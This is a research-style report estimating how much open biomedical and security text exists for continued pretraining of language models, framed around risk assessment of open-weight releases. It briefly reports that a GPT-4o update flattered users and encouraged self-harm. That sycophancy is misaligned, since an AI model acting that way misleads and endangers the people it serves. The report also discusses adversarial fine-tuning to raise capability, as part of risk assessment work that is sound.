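# Public biomedical and security text for continued pretraining: how much exists, who can obtain it, and whether it is the limit

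## What continued pretraining is and what can limit it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developer splits a very large body of writing into tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones and average about four bytes in English (roughly four characters, counting spaces). The developer then trains the model to predict each next token, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, after every batch so that the predictions improve. This first stage, called pretraining, now uses trillions of tokens. Later stages train the model to hold a conversation or carry out tasks.

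Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. It avoids calling most such models "open source" because their developers usually publish neither the training code nor the training data. Outsiders therefore usually cannot look up what text an open-weight model was trained on.

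Continued pretraining means giving a released model, called the base model, more next-token training on a large body of text, usually from one field. Instruction tuning uses a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, and teaches a model how to respond more than what to know. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at Cisco by continuing to pretrain Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, on 5.1 billion tokens of text about computer security. Models at this stage often fail to follow instructions, so the team tested theirs on questions with fixed answers and put five worked examples before each one. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes the team's later version, built for dialogue.

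Continued pretraining predates ChatGPT. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that the method helped most when a field's text was very different from the model's original training data. Biomedical text showed the largest gains. Researchers argued for years over whether to continue pretraining a general model or train a specialist model from scratch. For French medical text, a team that started from a general model got competitive results with a smaller corpus and at a fraction of the cost.

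According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), the main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses some of its general ability as it learns the new field. Kassianik and colleagues saw a mild case, with the score on a broad test of general knowledge falling from 61.7% to 59.3%. The usual defence is replay, mixing general text into the specialist text, which can take up a large share of the training. *DACP* (2025), which applies continued pretraining to summarising phone conversations, combined 25 billion tokens from its own field with 25 billion general ones, doubling the compute without adding any specialist text. Replay may also improve results on the target task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which it raised data efficiency on that task by as much as 2.06 times.

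### Why the size of a corpus matters to a risk assessment

If a closed model turns out to be hazardous, its developer can patch or withdraw it. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Nobody can do the same for published weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but other copies remain on private machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, was being downloaded over three million times a month.

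The decision to release a model therefore covers whatever anyone later does to it. Assessors often look at marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. That comparison is useful, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that making it at release does not settle how much harm could follow, since later training can change the model.

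Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI similarly objected, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, that developers had been testing only the released version of a model. Before gpt-oss came out, they trained modified versions of it to be as capable as they could make them in biology and in security, and compared these with other models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that a rigorous assessment should include the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight release whose developer had reported such tests.

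Those tests relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. They did not directly measure what a large body of specialist text would add. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data limits anyone. An assessor who cannot measure this by experiment can still estimate the main inputs, which are how much text exists, who can get it, and how much of it was already in the model's training data. A hospital or security firm deciding whether to train its own model needs the same figures.

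### Two ways for training to run out

Suppose a field has 10 billion unique tokens of openly obtainable text. (Unique tokens are those left after removing duplicates, each counted once however often a model trains on it.) A university group with computing time for only 2 billion tokens would leave 8 billion unused, so its training is compute-bound, and finding more text would not help. A company with computing time for 400 billion tokens could train on the whole collection forty times, but repetition would stop helping long before the fortieth pass. The company's training is then data-bound, because it would benefit from new text but not from more computing time.

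*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) draws the same contrast between scarce text, where extra compute only allows more passes over the same material, and plentiful text, where compute is the constraint. Some cases fall in between. A group with time to train on 20 billion tokens would go through all the text twice, and a third pass would probably still help a little. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, also call this case compute-bound, because they use the term whenever further training on repeated or paraphrased text still lowers the model's prediction error. They call training model-bound when the model is too small to gain from more text or compute. For judging the supply of text, it is clearer to reserve "compute-bound" for training that leaves usable text unused, and to treat the cases in between as a question about repetition.

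Note that both labels describe a particular group training a particular model. The field in the example had the same 10 billion tokens throughout.

### How much compute a corpus takes

A short rule links the size of a corpus to the computing it requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the factor of six comes from. To predict the next token, the model makes a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, which takes roughly twice as many operations, or about four per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations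 per parameter for each token.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. For these models, the rule counts only the parameters active for a given token, so training one may take much less compute than its total parameter count suggests.

The token count covers everything the model trains on, including repeats. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes it as the number of unique tokens times the number of passes. Continued pretraining usually adds replay on top. With N parameters, U unique specialist tokens, E passes and R tokens of replay, the rule becomes

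C ≈ 6 × N × (U × E + R)

and only U measures the supply of specialist text. Two projects with the same compute can differ widely in how much new material their models see.

The rule leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted part grows with the length of the text but is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the rule and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

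For one pass over the Cisco corpus, the rule gives 6 × 8 billion × 5.1 billion, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a standard chip for this work, near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and say that training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, a single chip would need about 170 hours. A model of 70 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would need about 29,000 chip-hours. These estimates cover one successful run and leave out trial runs and the preparation of the text, which can take a lot of work.

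The rule also shows how small most continued pretraining is beside the original training. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, European Union guidelines give someone who modifies a general-purpose model a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Because the parameter count stays the same, the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens. A model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 5 trillion further tokens to meet the test, far more than a corpus of a few billion provides.

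### Three views of the limit

Lovelace, Belardi and three colleagues at Cornell write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) that "data, not compute, is the bottleneck." They argue that compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, and that the collections available in specialised domains are often orders of magnitude smaller than a training budget could use. Their examples are mathematics, code and languages with little written material, so the claim needs checking separately for biomedicine and for security. Replay, which mixes general text into the training data, does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies a setting where general text is practically unlimited and text from the target field is scarce, but adding more general text does not increase the amount of text from that field.

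Kassianik and colleagues offer some direct evidence that security text is scarce. They report that earlier security models were typically trained on fewer than 2 billion tokens, while projects in other fields often use tens or hundreds of billions. Their own web crawl collected over 4 TiB of raw material, of which less than 25 GiB, about 0.6%, remained as clean text. That yield is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks, because part of the loss was page markup and other non-text material, and the team ran a new crawl instead of searching an existing web-scale collection. The figure therefore depends on their crawler and filters as well as on how much people have written about security.

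The opposite view is that most groups have more usable text than they have compute to process it. In *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025) take a compute limit as given and ask how much replay and how many new tokens to fit inside it, though their test case was adding French to a model, not a science. Qin and colleagues used over 250,000 H100-hours on their study and still could fit their scaling laws only for models of up to 600 million parameters. Those hours covered many training runs from scratch, however, so they are better evidence of how much compute research on training needs than of how much a single run needs.

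How much compute limits continued pretraining seems to depend heavily on who is doing it. One pass of a small model over the Cisco corpus takes 170 chip-hours, which is within reach of a modest laboratory. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on compute but couldn't afford to build a comparable model from scratch. Most groups could lack compute while the few that worry an assessor have plenty.

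General models may also already know the field, in which case neither limit matters much. Wallace and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two still scored about the same on biology tests after similar later training. The researchers cautiously suggested that further pretraining on biology might not bring quick gains. However, this is one comparison between two different models, and gpt-oss still trained on about half of a large collection. Casper and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering the pretraining text substantially reduced models' knowledge of a part of biology. So the text does matter at some point, even if the last doubling of it adds little.

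Results from specialist models add mixed support for this view. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) found that three biomedical models did worse than the general models they came from, although the task mostly required finding information in a supplied document and may not have tested medical knowledge. In the Cisco tests, a 70-billion-parameter general model beat the 8-billion-parameter specialist model on three of four security benchmarks. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes the published results as inconsistent and cites a finding that further training can do harm when the new text diverges from the model's original training text. That seems to conflict with Gururangan and colleagues' finding that distant fields gain the most.

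These positions conflict less than they seem to. Text could be scarce in security and ample in biomedicine, and a corpus that takes a university a year to train on might take a large company an afternoon. To decide between the positions in a given case, an assessor can estimate several quantities in order. Archives report their holdings in articles, records or gigabytes, so the first step is to convert those into tokens, and the second is to count the open biomedical text and the open security text. The assessor then checks the terms on which people can obtain the text and subtracts whatever the base model was already trained on. Repeating the remaining text can extend the supply, and so can adding synthetic text, which a model writes from source documents. The last step is to compare the total with the gains that researchers have measured and judge whether text or compute is the limit.

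## How to turn record counts and file sizes into tokens

There are two simple ways to convert an archive's record count or file size into tokens:

tokens ≈ records × mean tokens per record

tokens ≈ bytes of clean text ÷ bytes per token

To convert a record count, an assessor runs a random sample of records through a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and multiplies the average number of tokens per record by the number of records. To convert file sizes, the assessor reduces the files to the text a model would read, adds up the bytes and divides by about four. Using file sizes is usually safer because a record can be anything from a one-paragraph abstract to a textbook. Doing both is still worthwhile, since a large disagreement often means that one of the inputs is not what it seemed.

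### PubMed Central both ways

PubMed Central is an archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. Part of it is in the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text described by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They took the articles whose licences allow any reuse, converted them from XML to lightly formatted text, and filtered out non-English and very short documents. They report a result of 3,829,689 articles and 147.1 GB. At four bytes per token, that is 36.8 billion tokens, or about 9,600 per article.

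Every figure in the paper's token column is a size in gigabytes divided by four, so Kandpal and colleagues evidently used the same shortcut, and their 36.8 billion tokens for this source doesn't independently confirm the estimate. The estimate can be checked against the notes published with the training data, Common Pile's *Comma v0.1 dataset*, which give counts from the project's own tokenizer. By those counts, PubMed Central has 36.6 billion tokens, or 4.02 bytes per token. The whole filtered collection has 463.6 billion tokens in 1,838 GB, or 3.97 bytes per token, so four is a very good divisor for mostly English text.

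The first method needs a figure for tokens per article from another source. *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenMedText, a set of 121,489 articles from the open-access publisher MDPI plus 29 medical textbooks. It reports token counts from the tokenizer for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The 3,604 articles from *Antibiotics* average about 7,400 tokens each (26.6 million in total), and the 16,218 from *Cancers* average about 8,900 (144.4 million in total). The mean across all the articles is about 7,400. Multiplying that by 3.83 million articles gives 28 billion tokens, 23% below the estimate from file size.

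Much of the gap probably comes from what text each team kept. Choi and colleagues removed reference lists, tables, figures and captions, while Kandpal and colleagues describe no such step for PubMed Central. Different tokenizers and a different mix of journals would also contribute. Each estimate is right for the text it describes, so an assessor should use the one that matches what the model will train on.

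### When record counts mislead

The most common problem is that a record's name can be misleading about its contents. The Common Pile, for example, holds abstracts and full papers from arXiv, a preprint archive, as separate sources. The abstracts average about 230 tokens and the papers nearly 20,000, so multiplying the number of abstracts by the average length of a paper would inflate the estimate more than eighty times.

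Most records in the Biodiversity Heritage Library appear to be single pages, although Kandpal and colleagues describe it as over 42 million books and documents. The filtered version has 15 million records and 9.8 billion tokens, or about 650 tokens per record. Pre-1929 books elsewhere in the collection average about 99,000 tokens each, so treating all 42 million items as books of that length would give an estimate of about 4 trillion tokens.

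Counts of the same source can also differ. Common Pile (2025) reports 4.07 million PubMed Central articles before filtering, but its listing of raw files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, shows 5.33 million rows. For patents, the paper reports 20.3 million documents and the listing shows only 16.2 million rows. At 9,600 tokens per article, the choice between the two PubMed Central counts changes the estimate by 12 billion tokens.

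Finally, the calculation needs the mean record length, not the median. The median textbook in OpenMedText has about 120,000 tokens. Multiplying that by 29 books gives 3.5 million, less than half the true total of 7.7 million, because a few very long books hold much of the text. A small sample can easily miss these books. OpenMedText also includes a textbook with only 913 tokens, presumably because text extraction failed.

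### When file sizes mislead

Dividing bytes by four only works on clean text. The raw Common Pile is 7,558 GB, which would give an estimate of 1.9 trillion tokens, but filtering and removing duplicates left about a quarter of that. Most of the loss was in computer code and web pages, while PubMed Central lost only 7%.

Markup is one reason raw files are larger than their useful text. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a summary of a 2026 Microsoft AI technical report, Wikipedia's markup is about three times as long as the rendered page. Microsoft's team still trained on the markup because the available converters often damaged tables and other structured parts. Whether markup counts as waste therefore depends on the project, and the same question arises for tables and references in scientific articles.

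Cleaning also removes much of the text in scanned documents. Optical character recognition software, which turns page images into text, makes mistakes, especially on old print. Kandpal and colleagues dropped documents whose words were too improbable to be ordinary English. Together with their other filters, this removed 26% of the bytes in the Library of Congress books and 37% in the pre-1929 books. An archive of scanned reports could easily shrink by a third before training.

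The number of bytes per token also varies with the kind of text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests language models by how well they compress text, gives figures for the tokenizers of 80 models:

| Kind of text | Median bytes per token | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 4.8 | 4.1–5.0 |
| Biology preprints | 4.5 | 3.7–4.8 |
| English encyclopaedia | 4.2 | 3.6–4.5 |
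| Mathematics papers | 3.6 | 3.1–3.9 |
| C++ code | 3.4 | 2.7–3.7 |
| Non-English encyclopaedia | 3.4 | 1.9–4.2 |

Variation in bytes per token matters more for security than for biomedicine, because security text mixes prose with code. At the median rates, 100 GB of computer science papers would be 21 billion tokens, while 100 GB of C++ would be 30 billion.

It is not clear that technical writing itself takes more tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared ten tokenizers and found that essays compress about 25% better than technical text, but in the table above, biology preprints compress better than an encyclopaedia. I think the two results probably differ because symbols, numbers and formatting raise the token count, while long technical words do not.

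Text in other scripts can be much further from four bytes per token. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, while a letter in Hindi or Bengali takes three. Even so, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which presents a tokenizer built with Indian languages in mind, reports only 1.8 to 2.2 bytes per token for such scripts, against 4.2 to 5.0 for English. Dividing the size of a Hindi or Bengali file in bytes by four would therefore miss about half the tokens.

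Some archives report their size in words instead of bytes. For the openly licensed scientific papers in the Common Pile, the ratio is about 1.25 tokens per word. It is higher for text with many numbers or several languages. For example, *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 billion words and 23 billion tokens for a collection of financial documents, or about 1.6 tokens per word.

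### Corpus size and tokens trained on

Developers rarely train on every source equally. They repeat the sources they think are good and use only a fraction of others, so the number of tokens a model trained on can be far from the number in the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues list both the size of each source and a token count, but the token count is for training:

| Source | Clean text (GB) | Tokens in the corpus (billions) | Times used | Tokens trained on, as the paper lists them (billions) |
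|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 147.1 | 36.6 | 1 | 36.8 |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 182.6 | 43.3 | 6 | 273.9 |
| US patents | 661.1 | 157.4 | 0.25 | 41.3 |
| All 30 sources | 1,838.3 | 463.6 | varies | 999.3 |

Reading the last column as corpus size understates the patents almost fourfold and overstates peS2o more than sixfold. The figure for PubMed Central is right only because the team used it once. Langlais and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the Common Pile as a collection of 1 trillion tokens, which is roughly the number the first model trained on. A second model trained on 2 trillion tokens from the same corpus by going through the mixture twice.

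You can find most errors of this kind by dividing bytes by tokens. Almost all real text has between about 2 and 5 bytes per token, but the patents would have 16 and peS2o only 0.67. LibreTexts, a set of open textbooks, has 3.6 GB in the paper and 93 million tokens in the dataset notes. That is 39 bytes per token, so one of the figures probably has a misplaced decimal point.

The gap can be just as wide in commercial training. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft's model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of mathematics by repeating 0.3 trillion unique ones, but on only 0.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion multilingual tokens available.

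### Duplicates and overlap

Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but many documents exist in slightly different versions. To catch these, Kandpal and colleagues compared runs of 20 consecutive words and treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of the runs.

This test can miss near-duplicates that differ by only a few words. A 5,000-word document contains 4,981 20-word runs, and changing one word breaks up to 20 of them, so about 25 scattered changes can bring the shared portion below 90%. A preprint and its published version could easily both be kept, although a model would learn little more from the second than from the first alone.

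Microsoft's team also collapsed web pages built from a common template and used a second model to find documents with similar meanings, keeping only a few from each group. No single matching threshold is correct. Looser matching removes more repetition but also some documents that differ in useful ways, so two careful teams can get different counts of unique text from the same files.

Overlap between archives raises a similar problem. PubMed Central and peS2o both contain openly licensed papers, and about 2.4 million of the papers in peS2o are labeled "medicine". Kandpal and colleagues looked for duplicates across all their sources, but their cleaning steps together removed only 6% of the PubMed Central articles and 3% of the peS2o papers. If the archives share many papers, most of the duplicates must still be there. It is quite plausible that the search missed them, because one archive's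 text came from XML files and the other's from PDFs, and the two conversions handle tables, references and line breaks differently.

You can bound the total size of two collections even if you don't know how much they overlap. The medical papers in peS2o hold about 17 billion tokens if their average length matches the whole collection's. If PubMed Central already contains all of them, the two together have 37 billion tokens, and if it contains none, they have 54 billion. Comparing article identifiers would narrow this range much more reliably than comparing text.

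Unique counts from separate publications cannot be added together, because each team removed duplicates only within its own collection. Even within one collection, a source's count can depend on the order in which duplicates are removed. Microsoft's team keeps each duplicate only in the highest-priority source that contains it, so changing one source can change the size of another.

### Giving the estimate as a range

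Langlais and colleagues count 1,998,647,168,282 tokens in their corpus. The count is exact for their tokenizer, but another tokenizer could easily change it by 10%. An assessor estimating training compute should use the base model's tokenizer. Bytes of clean text are better for comparing two corpora, because they do not depend on the tokenizer.

Applying the range of 3.7 to 4.8 bytes per token for biology preprints to the filtered PubMed Central set gives 31 to 40 billion tokens. Based on OpenMedText, removing references and tables could reduce the total to about 28 billion. A reasonable statement would be "about 37 billion tokens, range 28 to 40 billion, for 3.83 million openly licensed articles as of late 2024, after filtering, with overlap with other archives not subtracted." Readers need these conditions to combine the estimate with another.

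When you add the ranges for several sources, the range of the total depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose two sources each hold 20 billion tokens, give or take 5 billion. If the uncertainty comes from the choice of tokenizer, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and the total is 40 billion, give or take 10 billion. If it comes from separate random samples, the errors will partly cancel, and the margin is about 7 billion (the square root of 5² + 5²).

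A range of this width is precise enough for most decisions. One pass of an eight-billion-parameter model over 28 billion tokens would take about 930 hours on a single H100 at 40% of peak speed, and a pass over 40 billion would take about 1,330 hours. Few groups would have enough compute for the first but not the second. Mistaking peS2o's 274 billion training tokens for its size could change a decision, because a group with compute for 100 billion tokens would seem to have too little for one pass when it could train on the whole collection twice.

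## How much open biomedical text there is

As of mid-2026, the open biomedical literature contains about 73 billion tokens, after subtracting the overlap between archives. Full-text articles in PubMed Central make up almost three quarters of it. US life-science patents might add another 12 billion, though that figure depends on an assumption about what share of patents to count. "Open" here means that anyone can get the text in bulk without paying or applying for permission, regardless of how the licence lets them use it.

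### Abstracts in PubMed

PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's database of citations to biomedical papers. Each citation gives the title, authors and journal, and usually an abstract, but not the full text. Each year the library publishes the whole database as a set of baseline files and then posts updates. NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026) lists the baseline's size as 1,334 files but does not give the number of citations.

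For *A PubMed-Scale Dataset of Structured Biomedical Abstracts*, Chang, Song and colleagues (2026) downloaded the PubMed baseline and 98 update files on 3 May 2026. They found 40,451,610 citation records, of which 28,705,205 (71%) had an abstract.

Update files contain revised citations as well as new ones, so a simple tally could count some papers twice, but past growth suggests that this is not a large problem. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics* give 36,555,430 citations for fiscal year 2023, which ended that September. Growing from there to 40.45 million by May 2026 requires about 1.5 million new citations a year, and the library reports adding 1.5 to 1.7 million in each fiscal year from 2020 to 2023. Starting instead from the 35 millionth citation, which NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed Milestone* (2022) dates to 12 December 2022, gives 1.6 million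 a year.

Most of the missing abstracts belong to old papers. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE* (2023) gives the share of records with an abstract, by date, for MEDLINE, the large indexed part of PubMed. The share is only 3% for 1970–1974, because the library did not routinely include abstracts until 1975, and 88% for 2020 onwards. The stock of abstracts therefore grows a little faster than it would if only 71% of new records, the overall share, had one.

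A separate count gives a similar total. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), a study of how researchers write, used 24,463,208 PubMed records from 1990 to 2025 with English abstracts of at least six words. Adding the about 2.4 million MEDLINE abstracts from before 1990 brings the total to 26.8 million. Papers dated 2026, abstracts in other languages and older papers outside MEDLINE could plausibly account for the remaining 1.9 million.

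The best measurement of abstract length comes from *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023). The training corpus for Meditron, a family of medical models built on Llama 2, included 16.2 million PubMed abstracts totaling 5.65 billion tokens, or about 350 tokens each. Llama 2's tokenizer has a small vocabulary of 32,000 entries, so it tends to split text into more tokens than newer tokenizers do. If it is near the bottom of the range for biology preprints, 3.7 to 4.8 bytes per token, a tokenizer near the top would produce about 270 tokens for the same abstract.

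At 270 to 350 tokens each, 28.7 million abstracts contain roughly 9 billion tokens (7.7 to 10 billion). These abstracts span half a century, but together they are less than twice the size of Cisco's security corpus. *TransBERT* (2026) got about 22 million usable abstracts from the 31 million citations in the 2021 baseline, so the stock has grown slowly since then, by about 1.3 million abstracts (0.4 billion tokens) a year.

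### How many articles PubMed Central has

PubMed Central holds fewer papers than PubMed but has their full text, so it contains far more tokens. The whole archive is nearly twice the size of the part that outsiders can get in bulk, so it is easy to use the wrong count.

The whole PubMed Central archive had 11,327,616 articles in fiscal year 2025, up from 10,307,502 a year earlier, according to *About PMC*. It has grown by 0.9 to 1.0 million articles in each of the last four fiscal years, and by mid-2026 its home page listed 11.8 million. Anyone can read these articles for free, but many remain under ordinary copyright, and the library offers only some of them for bulk download.

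Most of what it does offer is in the Open Access Subset, a set of articles under Creative Commons or similar licences. PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets* gives the size of the subset only as "millions". Older figures allow an estimate:

- 2 million articles in May 2018, according to infoDOCKET's *Now Home to More than 5 Million Articles* (2018)
- more than 2.75 million in December 2020, from an archived copy of PubMed Central's *Text Mining Collections*
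- 4.47 million by August 2023, the number that Hernández Cano and colleagues collected

Between the last two dates, the subset grew by about 640,000 articles a year. At that rate, it would have reached 6.3 million by mid-2026.

A recent training corpus gives almost the same number. In *TheBioCollection*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a biology model partly on 6.43 million documents labelled "PubMed". These average 7,600 tokens, far too long for abstracts, so they are almost certainly full articles from PubMed Central. The agreement may be partly luck, because the team describe using only resources that permit commercial use. If they left out papers with non-commercial licences, the whole subset must be larger than 6.43 million.

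Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025), in *Biomed-Enriched*, put the subset at only about 4.5 million articles. That is hardly more than the 2023 figure, so they may have worked from an older copy. A fair estimate for mid-2026 is 6.4 million articles, with a range of 6 to 7.5 million. Anyone who needs an exact number can count the articles in the inventory file that PubMed Central's *Cloud Service* updates daily, counting each article only once if it has several versions.

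A narrower count includes only articles whose licences allow reuse for any purpose. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues found 4.07 million of these in late 2024, before filtering. The subset should have had about 5.3 million articles by then, so roughly 77% of it was openly licensed. The same share today would be about 4.9 million articles. This estimate is less certain than the other counts because the Common Pile's own listing has many more raw files than the 4.07 million reported in the paper.

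The library also offers author manuscripts, which are the accepted versions of papers that researchers deposit under their funders' rules. There were more than 500,000 in 2018, and the library still describes them as "hundreds of thousands". Those with Creative Commons licences are also in the Open Access Subset. It seems reasonable to guess that around 600,000 are outside the subset.

The library also reports having thousands of books and documents in an open collection. If there were 5,000, each as long as the average textbook in OpenMedText, they would hold 1.3 billion tokens, but many of the documents are probably shorter.

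### Article length, and why earlier corpora disagree

The number of tokens per article has varied by a factor of two between training corpora:

| Corpus | Articles (millions) | Tokens in articles (billions) | Tokens per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMedText | 0.12 | 0.9 | 7,400 |
| Literature used by Seo and colleagues | 6.43 | 48.8 | 7,600 |
| GAP-Replay (for Meditron) | 5.04 | 41.9 | 8,300 |
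| Common Pile | 3.83 | 36.8 | 9,600 |
| Corpus for PMC-LLaMA | 4.8 | over 75 | 15,600 |

GAP-Replay, the corpus that Hernández Cano and colleagues built for Meditron, has 48.1 billion tokens: 41.9 billion in articles, 5.65 billion in abstracts, 0.11 billion in clinical guidelines and 0.42 billion of general text for replay. The team included an abstract only when they could not find the full article, and matched records by PubMed identifier to avoid counting a paper twice.

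The corpus for PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, has much more text from a similar number of papers. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) selected 4.8 million papers with PubMed Central identifiers, which they report contain over 75 billion tokens. They added 30,000 textbooks from libraries and publishers, with about 4 billion tokens.

Both teams took their papers from S2ORC, a large collection of academic papers in machine-readable form, so the source does not explain the difference. Tokenizers probably don't either, since Meditron's comes from the Llama family, which PMC-LLaMA also builds on. The difference more likely comes from what each team removed. Hernández Cano and colleagues removed bibliographies, acknowledgments, tables and figures. Wu and colleagues describe similar cleaning for their textbooks but not for their papers.

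But references and tables are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the Common Pile apparently kept them and still has only 9,600 tokens per article. S2ORC files also contain metadata and annotations, and if Wu's team counted tokens before removing these, the total would be much too high. Whatever the cause, 75 billion tokens is not a reliable estimate of the readable text in 4.8 million papers.

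The size of the collection is also a poor guide to how much text the model was trained on. Wu and colleagues filled each training batch with books, papers and general text in the ratio 15:4:1, and trained for five passes over the 4 billion tokens of books, which comes to 20 billion tokens. At that ratio, training would have used only about 5.3 billion tokens from papers, or 7% of those collected, and about 27 billion tokens altogether. Touchent and colleagues say PMC-LLaMA processed 75 billion tokens of papers and textbooks, which seems to confuse the size of the collection with the amount of training.

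Setting PMC-LLaMA aside, the average article has between 7,400 and 9,600 tokens, and GAP-Replay's 8,300 is a sensible middle value. Applied to the counts above, it gives:

| Part of PubMed Central, mid-2026 | Articles (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 11.8 | 98 | 87–113 |
| Open Access Subset | 6.4 | 53 | 44–72 |
| Openly licensed part of the subset | 4.9 | 41 | 34–55 |
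| Author manuscripts outside the subset | 0.6 | 5 | 3–9 |

The figure for the whole archive is the least certain, because its articles go back to the late 1700s and nobody has shown that the older ones are as long as those in recent corpora. Even so, roughly 40 billion tokens are free to read on the site but not included in the bulk datasets.

The Open Access Subset gains about 5 billion tokens a year at its recent rate, which could rise. STM's *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures* reports that 44% of the world's research articles in 2025 were gold open access, meaning the publisher makes them free as soon as they appear. The number published each year has quadrupled in a decade, to nearly two million. However, these figures cover all subjects, and the growth of PubMed Central as a whole has not sped up in recent years.

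### Open papers elsewhere and preprints

Hernández Cano and colleagues found 444,521 open-access papers in S2ORC that PubMed lists but PubMed Central does not hold. These make up about 9% of all the full papers they collected, and would contain around 3.7 billion tokens at the average length.

This result also helps estimate the overlap between PubMed Central and peS2o, which derives from S2ORC. Besides the 2.4 million medical papers in peS2o, Kandpal and colleagues count 1.5 million in biology. A paper can have both labels, so the total is between 2.4 and 4 million. If only about 9% of open biomedical papers are missing from PubMed Central, most of those in peS2o are already there, and adding the whole set would count the same articles twice. Biology papers that PubMed does not index are an exception, and the 9% figure does not measure how many of those exist.

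Preprints are papers that researchers post before a journal has reviewed them. The two main servers are bioRxiv for biology and medRxiv for medicine. Seo and colleagues report 0.47 million documents and 4.6 billion tokens from bioRxiv, and 0.11 million documents and 0.58 billion tokens from medRxiv. The medRxiv preprints are shorter, averaging about 5,300 tokens each, compared with 9,800 for bioRxiv. There may be fewer distinct papers than documents, because authors often post revised versions and a check for exact duplicates wouldn't remove them.

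A preprint adds to the supply of open text unless PubMed Central also has an open copy, either as the journal article or as the preprint itself, since the *PMC Open Access Subset* includes some preprints. Many preprints later appear in journals, but subtracting all of those would be slightly wrong, because when the journal version is behind a paywall, the preprint is the only open copy of the full text.

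The two servers would add between almost nothing, if every preprint had such a copy, and 5.2 billion tokens, if none did. The midpoint, about 2.6 billion, is a good enough estimate, because an error of ten percentage points in the overlap would change the total by only about half a billion tokens.

bioRxiv and medRxiv, which opened in 2013 and 2019, have together gained an average of a little under half a billion tokens a year. The current rate is probably higher.

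### Protocols, guidelines and clinical writing

Some sites, such as protocols.io, collect laboratory methods that researchers have written up separately from their papers. These sites hold far less text than the methods sections of ordinary articles. If methods take up a fifth of an article, the Open Access Subset contains over 10 billion tokens of them, while a repository with 100,000 protocols of 2,000 tokens each would have 0.2 billion. Matching the articles would take more than five million protocols, so the exact number on these sites makes no practical difference to the total.

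Clinical guidelines are also a small source. Hernández Cano and colleagues gathered 46,469 guidelines from 16 organisations, including the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, totalling 113 million tokens. Guidelines are authoritative, so they may be useful out of proportion to their size, and a team can repeat them in training, but they add little unique text.

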